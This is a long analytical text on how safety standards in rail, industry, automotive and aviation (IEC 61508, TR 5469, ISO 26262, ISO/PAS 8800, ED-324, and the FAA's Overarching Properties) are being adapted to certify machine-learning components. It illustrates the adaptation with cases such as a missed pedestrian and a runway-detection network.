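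The failure targets are another obstacle. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts them with the 80–99% accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models, and cites the gap as a reason railways do not use AI for such functions. The comparison is rough, because a safety function can combine many images or several sensors before it acts. But if a function depended on a single classification, 99% accuracy would mean one failure in 100 demands, which is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 4 would require at least 100 times fewer failures.

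Braband and Schäbe suggest treating the model's mistakes like random hardware failures and allotting them part of the system's permitted failure rate. An assessor would have to analyse the model closely, because enough operating experience is hard to accumulate. They put the experience needed for SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, at 300 million hours without a failure. Ten thousand identical systems running day and night would take almost three and a half years to reach that total, and the count might have to restart if the model were retrained.

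A seemingly simpler repair would be to write new tables, since their format is easy to extend. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes tables that might list the development steps for a particular kind of AI and the measures for each SIL. These measures would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary programs, and according to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could show this in practice.

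### The additions for AI

The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began with a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469. AI specialists wrote it with members of the group responsible for IEC 61508. They expected to publish it in mid-2022, but it appeared in January 2024. India then adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

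The report sorts uses of AI in two ways. The first is by how much influence the AI has on safety. Level A covers AI inside the safety system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing that system. Level C covers AI with an indirect effect, such as a program that changes how often the safety system has to act. Level D covers AI that is so well isolated that it has no effect on safety.

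The second classification sorts technology by whether anyone knows how to assure its safety. Existing standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they cover part of the problem and additional methods can cover the rest. No adequate methods are known for Class III. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the code libraries that run a neural network are typically Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

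For Class II, the report suggests setting out the properties that the data, the training and the finished system should have, then choosing methods and acceptance criteria for each. It also describes protective designs, such as a conventional program that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits.

An annex reviews IEC 61508's software tables row by row. It describes many of the techniques as "applicable to AI technology elements as well", but this finding is limited because the annex is about Class I elements. According to the annex, coding standards work for the libraries but are very difficult to apply to models. The only comment on the fifth row is that the entry is under review for future editions.

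KAN's article, written while the report was still a draft, criticised the classes as partly circular. A technology's class depends on whether it can comply with safety standards, not on the technology's features, yet the report was written because those standards do not deal with AI. Developers can use the classes to see where methods are missing, but two teams could put the same network in different classes.

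Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the report's picture of AI does not fit adaptive control. His examples include neural networks that NASA used to adjust aircraft controls, and some of these networks kept learning in flight. The passage he criticises describes an algorithm combined with a model, whereas the corresponding passage in the Indian text describes a model and its parameters, so his objection may not fully apply to it. However, his examples also expose a limit of the report's classification table, which assumes that learning stops before the system enters service, except at level D, where the AI cannot affect safety.

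The committees are now turning the report into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements. Part 2 will give guidance on using AI within safety functions, protecting AI systems with conventional ones, and using AI as a development tool, according to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 will provide worked examples. Its comment period as a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, so several steps remained before publication.

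The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. KAN had reported that the revision made no provision for AI, but the draft of part 4 that went to a vote in February 2025 adds definitions for "software technology classes" under the heading of artificial intelligence. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), describes the edition as a technical revision that will replace the 2010 text. A European catalogue gave 7 September 2026 as the publication date for part 4 while still listing it as unpublished, and Lundteigen's text of July 2026 treated the 2010 edition as current. The gap between editions is therefore at least 16 years. The new definitions will help people use the same terms, but they do not specify what evidence a developer should produce.

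### Reports, specifications and standards

These documents differ in force. An international standard needs broad agreement, and a developer who claims to follow it must meet its requirements. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but fewer people have to agree on it, so committees use it for subjects that are still developing. Becker and colleagues explain that this makes research results available sooner.

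A company cannot comply with TR 5469 in the way it can comply with IEC 61508, because TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. ISO (2010), in the foreword to one such report, describes this type of document as "entirely informative". Even specialists sometimes mislabel such documents. Lundteigen, for example, calls TR 5469 a technical specification.

None of these documents is law on its own, though a law or contract can give any of them legal weight. IEC 61508, for example, is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law. Ladkin adds that courts treat even informative documents as guidance on good professional practice. Although TR 5469 imposes no requirements, a company that ignored it might have to explain why after an accident.

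### What a 2017 analysis found in ISO 26262

Carmakers faced the same problem earlier, because driver assistance depends on recognising people and objects. ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508, first appeared in 2011. It grades risks by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Like IEC 61508, it has tables of techniques.

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki searched the ten parts of the standard's first edition for places where a machine-learning component would need different treatment from ordinary software. They found five, all in the parts on hazard analysis and software development.

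They also assessed the 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assumed developers would use machine learning only for units, and judged whether each unit-level technique worked as it stood, needed adapting or did not apply.

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques, or about 40%, did not apply to trained networks. One was a rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no meaning for a network. Code walk-throughs needed adapting, because people cannot read a network line by line. Testing at the boundaries of the input range still worked, because the tester does not need to know how the component works inside. These were the researchers' judgements, and other engineers might have classified some techniques differently, but the researchers' explanation is convincing. The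 techniques were designed for languages such as C and Java, so they also fitted poorly with some well-established styles of programming unrelated to AI.

ISO published a second edition of ISO 26262 in 2018 and has since added two related documents. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, covers functions that cause harm without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can issue quickly but must later convert to a full standard or withdraw.

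| Recommendation in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of a hazard to include harm without a malfunction | ISO 26262 kept its definition, and ISO 21448 covers the subject |
| Require fault-finding methods designed for machine learning | ISO/PAS 8800 covers the development of AI components |
| Relax the demand for a complete specification where none is possible, and set requirements for training data | ISO/PAS 8800 covers data, but ISO 26262 still relies on specifications |
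| Discourage "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering | This does not seem to have become a rule, and some companies now build such systems |
| Describe techniques by their purpose instead of their details | The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 kept its tables of techniques |

Several of these ideas appear in the later documents, but this does not show that the analysis caused the changes. Work on ISO 21448, which Salay and colleagues cite, had already begun in 2017. Committees could cover missing subjects in new documents, but the two recommendations that would have changed ISO 26262's own method, on specifications and on techniques, made the least progress.

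### A missed pedestrian

A hypothetical car brakes automatically using a front camera and a neural network. At dusk, someone pushes a bicycle hung with shopping bags across the road. The camera and processor work and the code has no bugs, but the network classifies the person as background, so the car does not brake.

Engineers following ISO 26262 would have identified a failure to brake as dangerous. They would have designed the car to cope with a broken camera or corrupted memory and tested for programming errors. None of these faults occurred here. The standard defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour", and every part behaved as designed.

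If the specification required the car to detect every pedestrian, the engineers could call the missed pedestrian a malfunction, but someone would have to define "pedestrian" completely. TR 5469 illustrates this difficulty with a person in a wheelchair. Salay and colleagues suspect that no set of rules can capture such everyday categories and that examples will always be necessary. If the specification instead required the car to detect 99.9% of pedestrians, this miss could fall within the permitted 0.1%.

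ISO 21448 avoids this argument because it covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Its users look for "triggering conditions", such as dusk combined with an unusual outline, that expose a weakness in the function. They try to make known dangerous situations safer and use simulation and road tests to find unknown ones. In the dusk example, they might add radar or stop relying on the camera below a certain light level. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the braking system so much that he stops watching the road.

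ISO/PAS 8800 addresses why the network made the mistake, which these measures do not explain. The training images may include very few people with bicycles at dusk, or annotators may have labelled such people inconsistently. The engineers would set requirements for the data, correct the data to meet them, retrain the network and test it on images not used in training. They would also check that it had not become worse at recognising others, such as children on scooters.

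Engineers then have to assess the repair under the other two documents. A new radar can break, so it needs analysis under ISO 26262. The retrained network can have new weaknesses on the road, so the engineers have to repeat some of the work under ISO 21448.

Ladkin recounts how an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the last five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled Volvo's braking system and was relying on its own, which did not brake until a fraction of a second before impact. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 address weaknesses like the unstable classification, but neither had been published yet. Replacing one safety system with another is a more traditional problem, and ISO 26262 already had methods for analysing such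 a change in production cars, so better rules for AI would have covered only part of what went wrong.

### Wider coverage and more interfaces

Together, the three automotive documents cover much more of the pedestrian problem than ISO 26262 alone. Carmakers also kept their existing processes and evidence for hardware and ordinary code, which rewriting the standard could have disrupted.

The drawback is that people have to manage the boundaries between documents. Three documents form three pairs, each with a boundary. Adding a cybersecurity standard and UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, makes five documents and ten pairs. Someone has to check every pair, even though some cause no trouble.

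One boundary between the three documents depends on what caused a failure. When a test car fails to detect a pedestrian, the engineers may not know at first whether the cause was a fault, a limit of the design or a gap in the data. If a separate team handles each document, each team could reasonably assume that the case belongs to another.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 differ in how they determine how much evidence is enough. ISO 26262 scales its requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO 21448 has no such levels and requires developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria. A company building an ASIL D function therefore has to decide for itself how that level should affect its road tests and training data.

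Aviation's supplements avoid some of this difficulty because they follow DO-178C section by section. ISO 21448 has its own structure and vocabulary, so its users have to work out for themselves how it corresponds to ISO 26262. The annex to TR 5469 is closer to the aviation model, but it is only informative and mostly leaves out the trained network, where the difficulty is greatest.

Machine builders have long dealt with overlapping standards. ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061 arrived, and designers may choose either. Their committees wrote a joint report on using the two standards and, according to ISO, agreed that neither would change the report without the other's consent. This protects users from contradictory advice, but it also lets either committee block corrections to the report.

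A supplier whose vision software goes into both cars and factory robots may also have to explain the same neural network under ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers and under the IEC 61508 family for robot makers. Avoiding this duplication was one of the original reasons for having a general standard.

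## What happened when aviation standards met machine learning?

Neural networks that find a runway in a camera image have become a common test case for machine learning in aviation. The network marks points such as the runway's corners, and a computer uses them to calculate where the aircraft is on its approach. The FAA flight-tested one such system with Daedalean, which develops machine learning for aircraft. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), one aim was to learn whether the system could back up other navigation equipment if GPS failed. A joint committee has been working on a standard for such systems since 2019.

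### Why a trained network defeats the older method

Under DO-178C, engineers would describe a runway in writing, for example as two long edges that converge with distance. They would break the description into detailed requirements and write code for each one. Engineers who train a network skip most of those steps. They collect thousands of pictures, mark the runway in each, and run a program that adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until that output matches the marks.

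*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, compares this process with what existing standards assume. Those standards assume that behaviour comes from requirements and models that engineers write, whereas the network's behaviour comes from data. They assume that people can read and audit the software, but reading the network's weights does not show a person how it finds a runway. They also assume that engineers can trace source code to the functions it serves, but no weight belongs to a particular requirement, so engineers cannot use traceability to search the network for unintended behaviour.

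Coverage testing also loses most of its value. The network's short program runs the same lines for every picture. For each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every artificial neuron takes part to some degree in every answer, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. One photograph of a runway at noon might be enough, even if the network missed every runway at dusk. In ordinary code, special handling for dusk would probably have its own branch, and a coverage tool would show that no test had run it.

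A team could treat a model's weights as "parameter data items", DO-178C's category for separately stored settings. But it would then have to verify them, and no engineer can say what any one of a million weights should be.

Testing every input is impossible. The number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images with 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits. Most would look like static, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. The team therefore has to argue from a sample. EASA, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), said the main challenge is for developers to guarantee that a network trained on sampled data will perform adequately on data it has never seen.

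### The 2021 statement of concerns

SAE International, an engineering body that publishes aerospace and automotive standards, formed the joint committee with EUROCAE. The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), numbered AIR6988 and ER-022. Members assessed whether existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware were compatible with a typical machine-learning project. According to AIN's *SAE and EUROCAE Ask Whether Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2021), the document also surveys AI techniques, proposes uses for them in the air and on the ground, and sets out a staged plan for a new standard.

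Several of the concerns follow from the reliance on data. If the training pictures include few snow-covered runways, the network may behave unpredictably over snow, and conventional checks are poor at detecting this in advance. Another concern is how a network works with conventional equipment. Engineers usually describe a network's performance as probabilities, and the designers of an autopilot that uses its output have to allow for that uncertainty.

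Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee found traditional methods insufficient on their own. Tambon and colleagues went further, finding most existing standards inapplicable. If the old methods are only insufficient, developers can keep them and add to them, which is the approach the committee took.

### How the draft standard works

The new standard, ED-324 to EUROCAE and ARP6983 to SAE, is still a draft. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded set of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. For the runway system, the constituent might include the program that crops and brightens the camera image, the network, and the program that turns the network's output into corner positions. Developers assure the constituent as a single entity. They can treat it as a container for several pieces of software and hardware or as part of a single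 piece.

The boundary matters because a network's performance depends on what surrounds it. A change to the brightening program could make the network's answers worse without changing its weights. The boundary also marks where the new rules apply.

Inside it, developers follow a process of learning assurance. EASA defines this as planned and systematic work to show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The work must also show that the constituent meets its requirements and copes with new or disturbed inputs. For the runway network, the main steps might look like this:

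| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | States how accurate the corner positions must be, and for which airports, weather and light |
| Data management | Collects and labels pictures that represent those conditions, and separates them into training, validation and test sets |
| Model design | Builds, trains and tunes the network |
| Verification | Checks the data and the trained network against the requirements |
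| Implementation | Moves the network to the aircraft's computer and shows that its performance has not changed |

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. The draft puts a V for learning in front of the V for implementation, which makes a W. The idea came from earlier research by EASA and Daedalean, and their *CoDANN II* (2021) extended it to cover running the model on its final hardware.

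The last step needs separate attention because engineers train networks on powerful computers and run them on much smaller ones. They may, for example, round the weights to save memory, and the small loss of precision could shift the corners the network marks, even if the programmers have made no mistake.

The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect. It also treats safety in machine learning as meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some error. The two statements are compatible only if the requirements specify how much error is acceptable. As with the missed pedestrian, the hard decision is then in setting the requirements, because someone has to justify that limit and show that the rest of the aircraft can tolerate the errors.

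It is still unclear how a team would produce some of the evidence. In its guidance, EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much a network's performance may fall on new data, and it had to start a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways of establishing one. EASA also expects evidence about how a system represents its situation internally, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls the technical means of providing this evidence for neural networks "an open problem".

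That paper trains a network to find points on a runway and breaks its internal signals down into simpler components that people can interpret. It proposes that developers should at least show that a network separates content, such as the runway's shape, from style, such as the lighting, and relies mostly on the content. A network that does so gives engineers some reason to expect it to work in unfamiliar light. Unlike coverage testing, this method lets engineers look inside the network, but so far it has been demonstrated on one model.

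### Links to the existing standards

ED-324 leaves the existing standards unchanged. Engineers still begin with the system standard, ARP4754B, and the usual safety assessment, which determines how serious a failure would be. They use ED-324 for the constituent, then DO-178C for its software and DO-254 for its electronic hardware. They then return to the system standard to test the whole system. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new layer to DO-297, a standard for aircraft computers that run several functions at once, which also sits between the system and its parts.

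Companies can therefore keep much of what they already do. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor design for neural networks, treats compliance with DO-178C and DO-254 as a key consideration because ED-324 relies heavily on both.

The layers leave a gap. Under DO-178C, a team can show that its code meets the software requirements, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the team cannot tell from individual pieces of software or hardware whether the installed network still matches the trained one. It has to check this after putting the pieces together. The team must also meet DO-178C's coverage objectives for the code that runs the network. Doing so may reveal ordinary programming errors but provides little evidence of whether the aircraft can find the runway.

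### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of the standard applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. Developers can use it only up to Level C, the level for software whose failure could have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. Equivalent limits apply to air traffic systems.

| Subject | In the first issue? | Plans |
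|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning before service, Levels C and D | Yes | Publication by the end of 2026 |
| Levels A and B | No | The committee has not agreed on any guidance |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | No | Gap analysis due in June 2027, with coverage planned for the second issue |
| Learning during service | No | EASA's proposed rules would also prohibit it |
| Human factors | No | Report on concerns due by the end of 2026 |
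| Information security | No | Report on concerns due by the end of 2026 |

The same runway network could be within or above the Level C limit, depending on how it was used. If it only showed pilots a position to compare with their other instruments, the safety assessment might put it at Level C or D. If it guided the aircraft to touchdown in fog with nothing to check it against, an error could destroy the aircraft, and the standard would not apply. Researchers have looked for functions that fit within the limit. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), for example, presents a sign-classification network as certifiable at Level C.

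### A slipping timetable

In December 2023, about 40 members met in Brazil, with more than 100 others online, to work on draft 5B and resolve conflicting views, according to SAE Update (2024). The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. By August, the committee was presenting draft 7 and still working through the comments. EUROCAE then held its own 45-day public consultation. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

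ED-324 missed the June date. In late October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December, and there was no sign of publication by early December. The committee had planned to publish the worked examples in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives a date of June 2027. Companies may therefore have to apply the first issue of the standard for some months without the examples, which will be hardest for those that have never been through an approval of this kind.

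### EASA writes general rules first

EASA has been developing its own framework, partly because the EU's AI Act requires it to bring the Act's rules for high-risk systems into aviation law. It published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for every part of aviation. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas.

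Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying it would require developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. Developers would also have to monitor performance in service and make changes through a controlled process. The agency limits how critical an AI system can be at first and forbids learning during operation, much as ED-324 does.

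The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, which make decisions in ways people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-related uses. Taken literally, this would rule out the runway network, since nobody can follow its reasoning through the weights. EASA is less strict, asking for enough explanation for the people involved to use and oversee the system, with extra protection where full insight is impossible. That test seems more workable, but it depends on how good the extra protection is. For the runway network, the protection could be a conventional program that rejects any position inconsistent with the aircraft's other instruments.

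EASA also publishes concept papers, which set out its thinking before it makes rules. The latest, Proposed Issue 03, appeared on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, as well as "Level 3" systems, which can operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026).

These numbered levels describe how people and AI share the work. They are separate from the lettered levels, which describe how serious a failure would be. A runway network would be Level 1 if it advised the pilots, Level 2 if it steered the aircraft under their supervision, and Level 3 if it landed the aircraft without them. An advisory system can still need a high lettered level if pilots have no other way to notice that its advice is wrong.

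The concept paper therefore covers more than ED-324, but it is exploratory guidance. The proposed rules are not final either. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to publish its responses in September. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time to support these rules. The missed date suggests the concern was reasonable.

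While it waits, EASA handles early applications one by one, using special conditions based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

### The FAA starts with individual products

The FAA has preferred to learn from real applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls for using existing methods unless they are clearly inadequate and for beginning with functions where a mistake would do little harm. It also puts "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, ahead of "learning" systems, which keep changing.

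The avionics company Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing a slower conventional calculation. The network was Level D because it only gives advice. Collins and the FAA could therefore work out what evidence to require without much risk to passengers. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then recorded the agreed method in an issue paper, a document setting out how one applicant will show compliance on an unusual point.

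This case shows that a regulator can accept evidence for a trained network without a new standard. It was an easy test, though, because Collins already had a conventional calculation to compare the network with. Nobody has a formula for recognising a runway. Cofer, who co-wrote the account of the case, works for Collins.

The FAA worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. It has described several characteristics it wants developers to measure. For the runway system, these would include how far the marked corners are from their true positions, how much error to expect on new pictures, and how much the output changes when a picture is slightly altered. Developers would also have to show that their data cover the full range of valid inputs.

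The FAA has a point, because a careful team can follow every step and still produce a poor network. But if training pictures get into the test set, the network's results will look better than they should, and process rules exist to prevent such mistakes. ED-324 does require teams to test the trained network against performance requirements, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis. The disagreement could still be expensive for manufacturers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that a company may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product if the regulators do not converge. They work for manufacturers, though, so they have an interest in a single process.

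### A supplement on the outside and a rewrite on the inside

Like DO-178C's supplements, ED-324 covers one technology in a separate document, which developers use alongside the existing standards. But it adds a new life cycle of its own instead of going through the core text section by section and replacing passages, as those supplements do.

For the trained network within the constituent, ED-324 bases confidence largely on data quality and measured performance, instead of on requirements traced down to the code. That replaces a basic assumption of DO-178C. The draft therefore rewrites the existing approach for the learned part and extends it for everything around that part.

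This division is sensible because the false assumptions affect the network, not the thousands of lines of ordinary code elsewhere in the aircraft. Rewriting DO-178C for everyone would have disrupted work that has nothing to do with machine learning. TR 5469 makes a similar division for industrial systems. The drawback in aviation is that, where the layers meet, a team has to show that the network it trained is the one it installed.

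EASA is also combining rewriting with extension. It is writing a new general framework instead of amending each sector's rules, but it will then attach the framework to those rules.

### Whether the narrow scope is prudent

Excluding Levels A and B is prudent on current evidence. A team needs about 300,000 hours of representative operation without a major failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for that category. For catastrophic failures, where the limit is once in a billion hours, the team needs about 3 billion hours. For conventional software, regulators rely on the development process instead, but nobody has yet agreed on a process for neural networks that deserves the same trust at the highest levels.

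The exclusion also leaves no dangerous systems in service without rules, because EASA will not initially accept machine learning at Levels A and B, which keeps it out of those functions. But passengers go without any safety benefit it might bring there, and the committee gains little experience of the evidence such functions would need.

The omission of human factors and security is harder to defend because it affects systems that the standard does allow. A runway display may qualify for Level C because the pilots can notice and correct its mistakes. If they trust it too much, they become less likely to catch those mistakes, and Level C may be too low. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone might also paint markings near a runway to confuse the network, or tamper with its training pictures.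 Aviation's existing security standards deal with deliberate interference, but in August 2025 the committee was still planning a study of what they don't cover for machine learning.

The two reports due at the end of 2026 will assess concerns, as the 2021 statement did. More than five years later, that statement has still not led to a published standard. In Europe, EASA's rules should cover human factors sooner. Elsewhere, manufacturers and regulators will probably have to settle these questions one product at a time.

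## What happened when safety rules were rewritten instead?

Some people in aviation and road transport have tried starting again with fewer, more general requirements. An FAA-sponsored group reduced the aims of existing aircraft standards to three "Overarching Properties". UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, relies on a safety case instead of the tables of techniques used in older standards. In 2017 the FAA replaced its detailed design rules for small aircraft with broad performance requirements.

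### The Overarching Properties

The FAA's group wanted a small set of properties that would justify approving any product that had them all. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the idea with an imaginary oracle that is never wrong. If the oracle confirmed that an automated landing system had all the properties, a regulator could approve the system without knowing how the company built it. Real regulators have no oracle, so they still need evidence about the developers' work, but they can separate what must be true of the product from how anyone can show it.

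The work began at an invitation-only workshop in December 2015. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, gives the date as December 2005. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the same paper places the follow-up meetings in April and July 2016, and the timeline in Holloway's *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (2022) dates the workshop to 2015. In December 2005, the committee writing DO-178C was also only a year into its work.

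| Property | Definition | Informal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | "The defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior" | The developers specified the right product |
| Correctness | Under "foreseeable operating conditions", the implementation "is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" | The product does what they specified |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation beyond what the "defined intended behavior" requires has "no unacceptable impact" | Nothing extra in the product does harm |

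The desired behaviour is everything the people with a say in the product want it to do or avoid, including what regulations and the safety assessment require. The defined intended behaviour is the written record of this, usually a set of requirements. Foreseeable conditions include all known abnormal ones, and an impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. The group coined these awkward phrases on purpose, because people who see a familiar word such as "requirements" or "verification" tend to skip the definition and rely on their own.

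### The properties applied to a cabin-pressure warning

A warning that sounds when the cabin altitude exceeds 10,000 feet, except at high-altitude airports, can fail in three separate ways.

If the engineers forget to specify the exception for high airports, software that matches the specification has Correctness but lacks Intent, and crews get a false alarm every time they land at La Paz. If the specification is right but the program mixes up feet and metres, the product has Intent but lacks Correctness.

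Innocuity matters when the team reuses a program from an older aircraft and that program has a maintenance mode that silences the horn. Nobody asked for this mode on the new aircraft, so the team can leave it in only if they show that it cannot endanger a flight. Holloway gives this kind of reuse as one of two main reasons for the property. The other is that design decisions often create requirements that don't come from any stakeholder's need, and safety engineers have to check those too.

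Intent goes further back than DO-178C, to the needs behind the requirements, but it still depends on people knowing what they need. Developers may assume that the stakeholders have this knowledge, and the safety assessment is separate work that the properties do not cover. On Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005, the warning horn worked as designed, but the crew apparently mistook the cabin-altitude warning for another alarm that used the same horn, and all 121 people on board died. An argument for Intent would have exposed the problem only if someone had already realised that the two alarms needed different sounds.

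### What the three properties left out

The full description fits on one page. Besides the properties and eight definitions, it lists six things that must exist before anyone can show possession of the properties, eight constraints on how to show it, and two assumptions. For example, developers must define a process and follow it, keep their evidence under change control, and support Intent with stronger evidence at higher assurance levels.

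The page does not prescribe particular reviews or tests, or DO-178C's levels of requirements. A team with three layers of design between its specification and its program decides for itself how to check each layer against the one above. It then has to explain why those checks together show that the program meets the specification. Each applicant has to work out the detail that a committee once supplied for everyone, and the regulator has to assess it each time.

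Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient. Since 2016 their supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still deserves rejection, and by 2019 nobody had done so. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the definitions are so broad that almost any serious flaw counts as a missing need, a faulty implementation or a harmful extra. A counterexample would be hard to find even if the properties gave regulators little practical help. Holloway replies, correctly, that nobody has proved the current standards sufficient either, but those standards have a long and impressive safety record, which the properties don't yet have.

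### Why the group gave up on fixed criteria

During 2017 and 2018 the working group tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Some applied directly to the product, and others to the developer's processes, on the theory that good enough processes would reliably lead to products with the properties. By the summer of 2018, concurrent case studies by RESSAC, a European research project, had revealed deficiencies in both approaches.

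Holloway does not describe the deficiencies, so it is hard to tell whether better criteria would have worked. A likely problem is that criteria precise enough to settle a case have to specify particular kinds of evidence, as DO-178C's objectives do, and these may not suit the next technology. Making the criteria loose enough to suit every technology would leave most of the judgement to the assessor.

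In 2019 the group published only the properties and turned to explicit arguments. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) explains how to write one. The developer states a conclusion, the premises that support it and the reasoning that connects them, and ties each important term to a definition or document. The developer can also record "defeaters", statements that might lead a reader to reject the conclusion. An assessor then checks whether the argument has the proper form, whether the premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether they justify as much confidence as the decision needs.

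The guide's running example is a machine-learning subsystem that chooses a drone's manoeuvres to avoid collisions. By design, the guide leaves the subsystem's engineering merits to the people responsible for the system. A certification engineer can therefore learn from it how to analyse an argument, but not how much training data is enough.

### A worked argument for a drone

In *Overarching Properties as means of compliance*, Daw, Beecher and colleagues applied the method to a program that continuously estimates how a drone will move, so that the controls can steer it around obstacles. DO-178C would call for detailed requirements for the program's internal calculations, but those intermediate values mean little by themselves. What matters is whether the final estimate is close enough to the drone's real motion.

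The team therefore judged the program against a slower and more accurate model that runs on the ground, which engineers calibrate with test data from real drones. Each property got its own argument:

- For Intent, the team argued that the ground model is highly accurate and that the requirements cover the accuracy, robustness, memory and timing that the controls need.
- For Correctness, it argued that the finished program meets those requirements throughout the drone's flight envelope. Any estimate outside a conservative margin needs a separate analysis showing that the drone still behaves safely.
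- For Innocuity, it looked for behaviour that nobody had specified, such as numerical instability and known bugs left in the release, and argued from the safety assessment that none of it was dangerous.

Much of the argument depends on the ground model. If that model is wrong about gusty wind, the onboard program could match it exactly and still fly the drone into a tree. But the model's accuracy is a written premise, so a reviewer can see how much depends on it and ask for more support.

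The applicant would submit the planned argument before development, and the authority would respond with rebuttals until the two agreed. They would repeat this process at the end with the actual evidence. Needing so much negotiation for one component helps explain why the team proposed a hybrid approach that keeps DO-178C for the rest of the software.

### Trials on neural networks

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) uses as its example a backup power supply that keeps a flight data recorder running for several minutes after the aircraft loses normal power. Two small neural networks estimate the battery's health and remaining charge so that maintenance staff can avoid draining and recharging it unnecessarily. The team trained the networks on public lithium-ion battery data. The software was classed as Level D because a failure would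 have only minor consequences.

According to Daw and Holloway, the researchers established Innocuity for the network that monitors battery health but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative enough. In a later, more positive report, the same team wrote that it had sufficiently considered all the risks in its safety arguments. The two accounts are compatible, because a battery monitor can be harmless to the aircraft even if nobody has shown that its estimates are right.

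Daw and Holloway present this result as a sign that the properties can diagnose problems. The method did direct attention to a real weakness, but a team following ED-324 would probably have found the same weakness, because that draft also requires representative data.

The later report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), is about a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centre line after touchdown. The system is at Level A, where ED-324 does not yet apply. A neural network can always give a wrong answer to an ordinary picture that is new to it, and it cannot detect the error. The researchers therefore put cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network, and required the flight computer to report a failure if all three answers disagreed for ten consecutive cycles.

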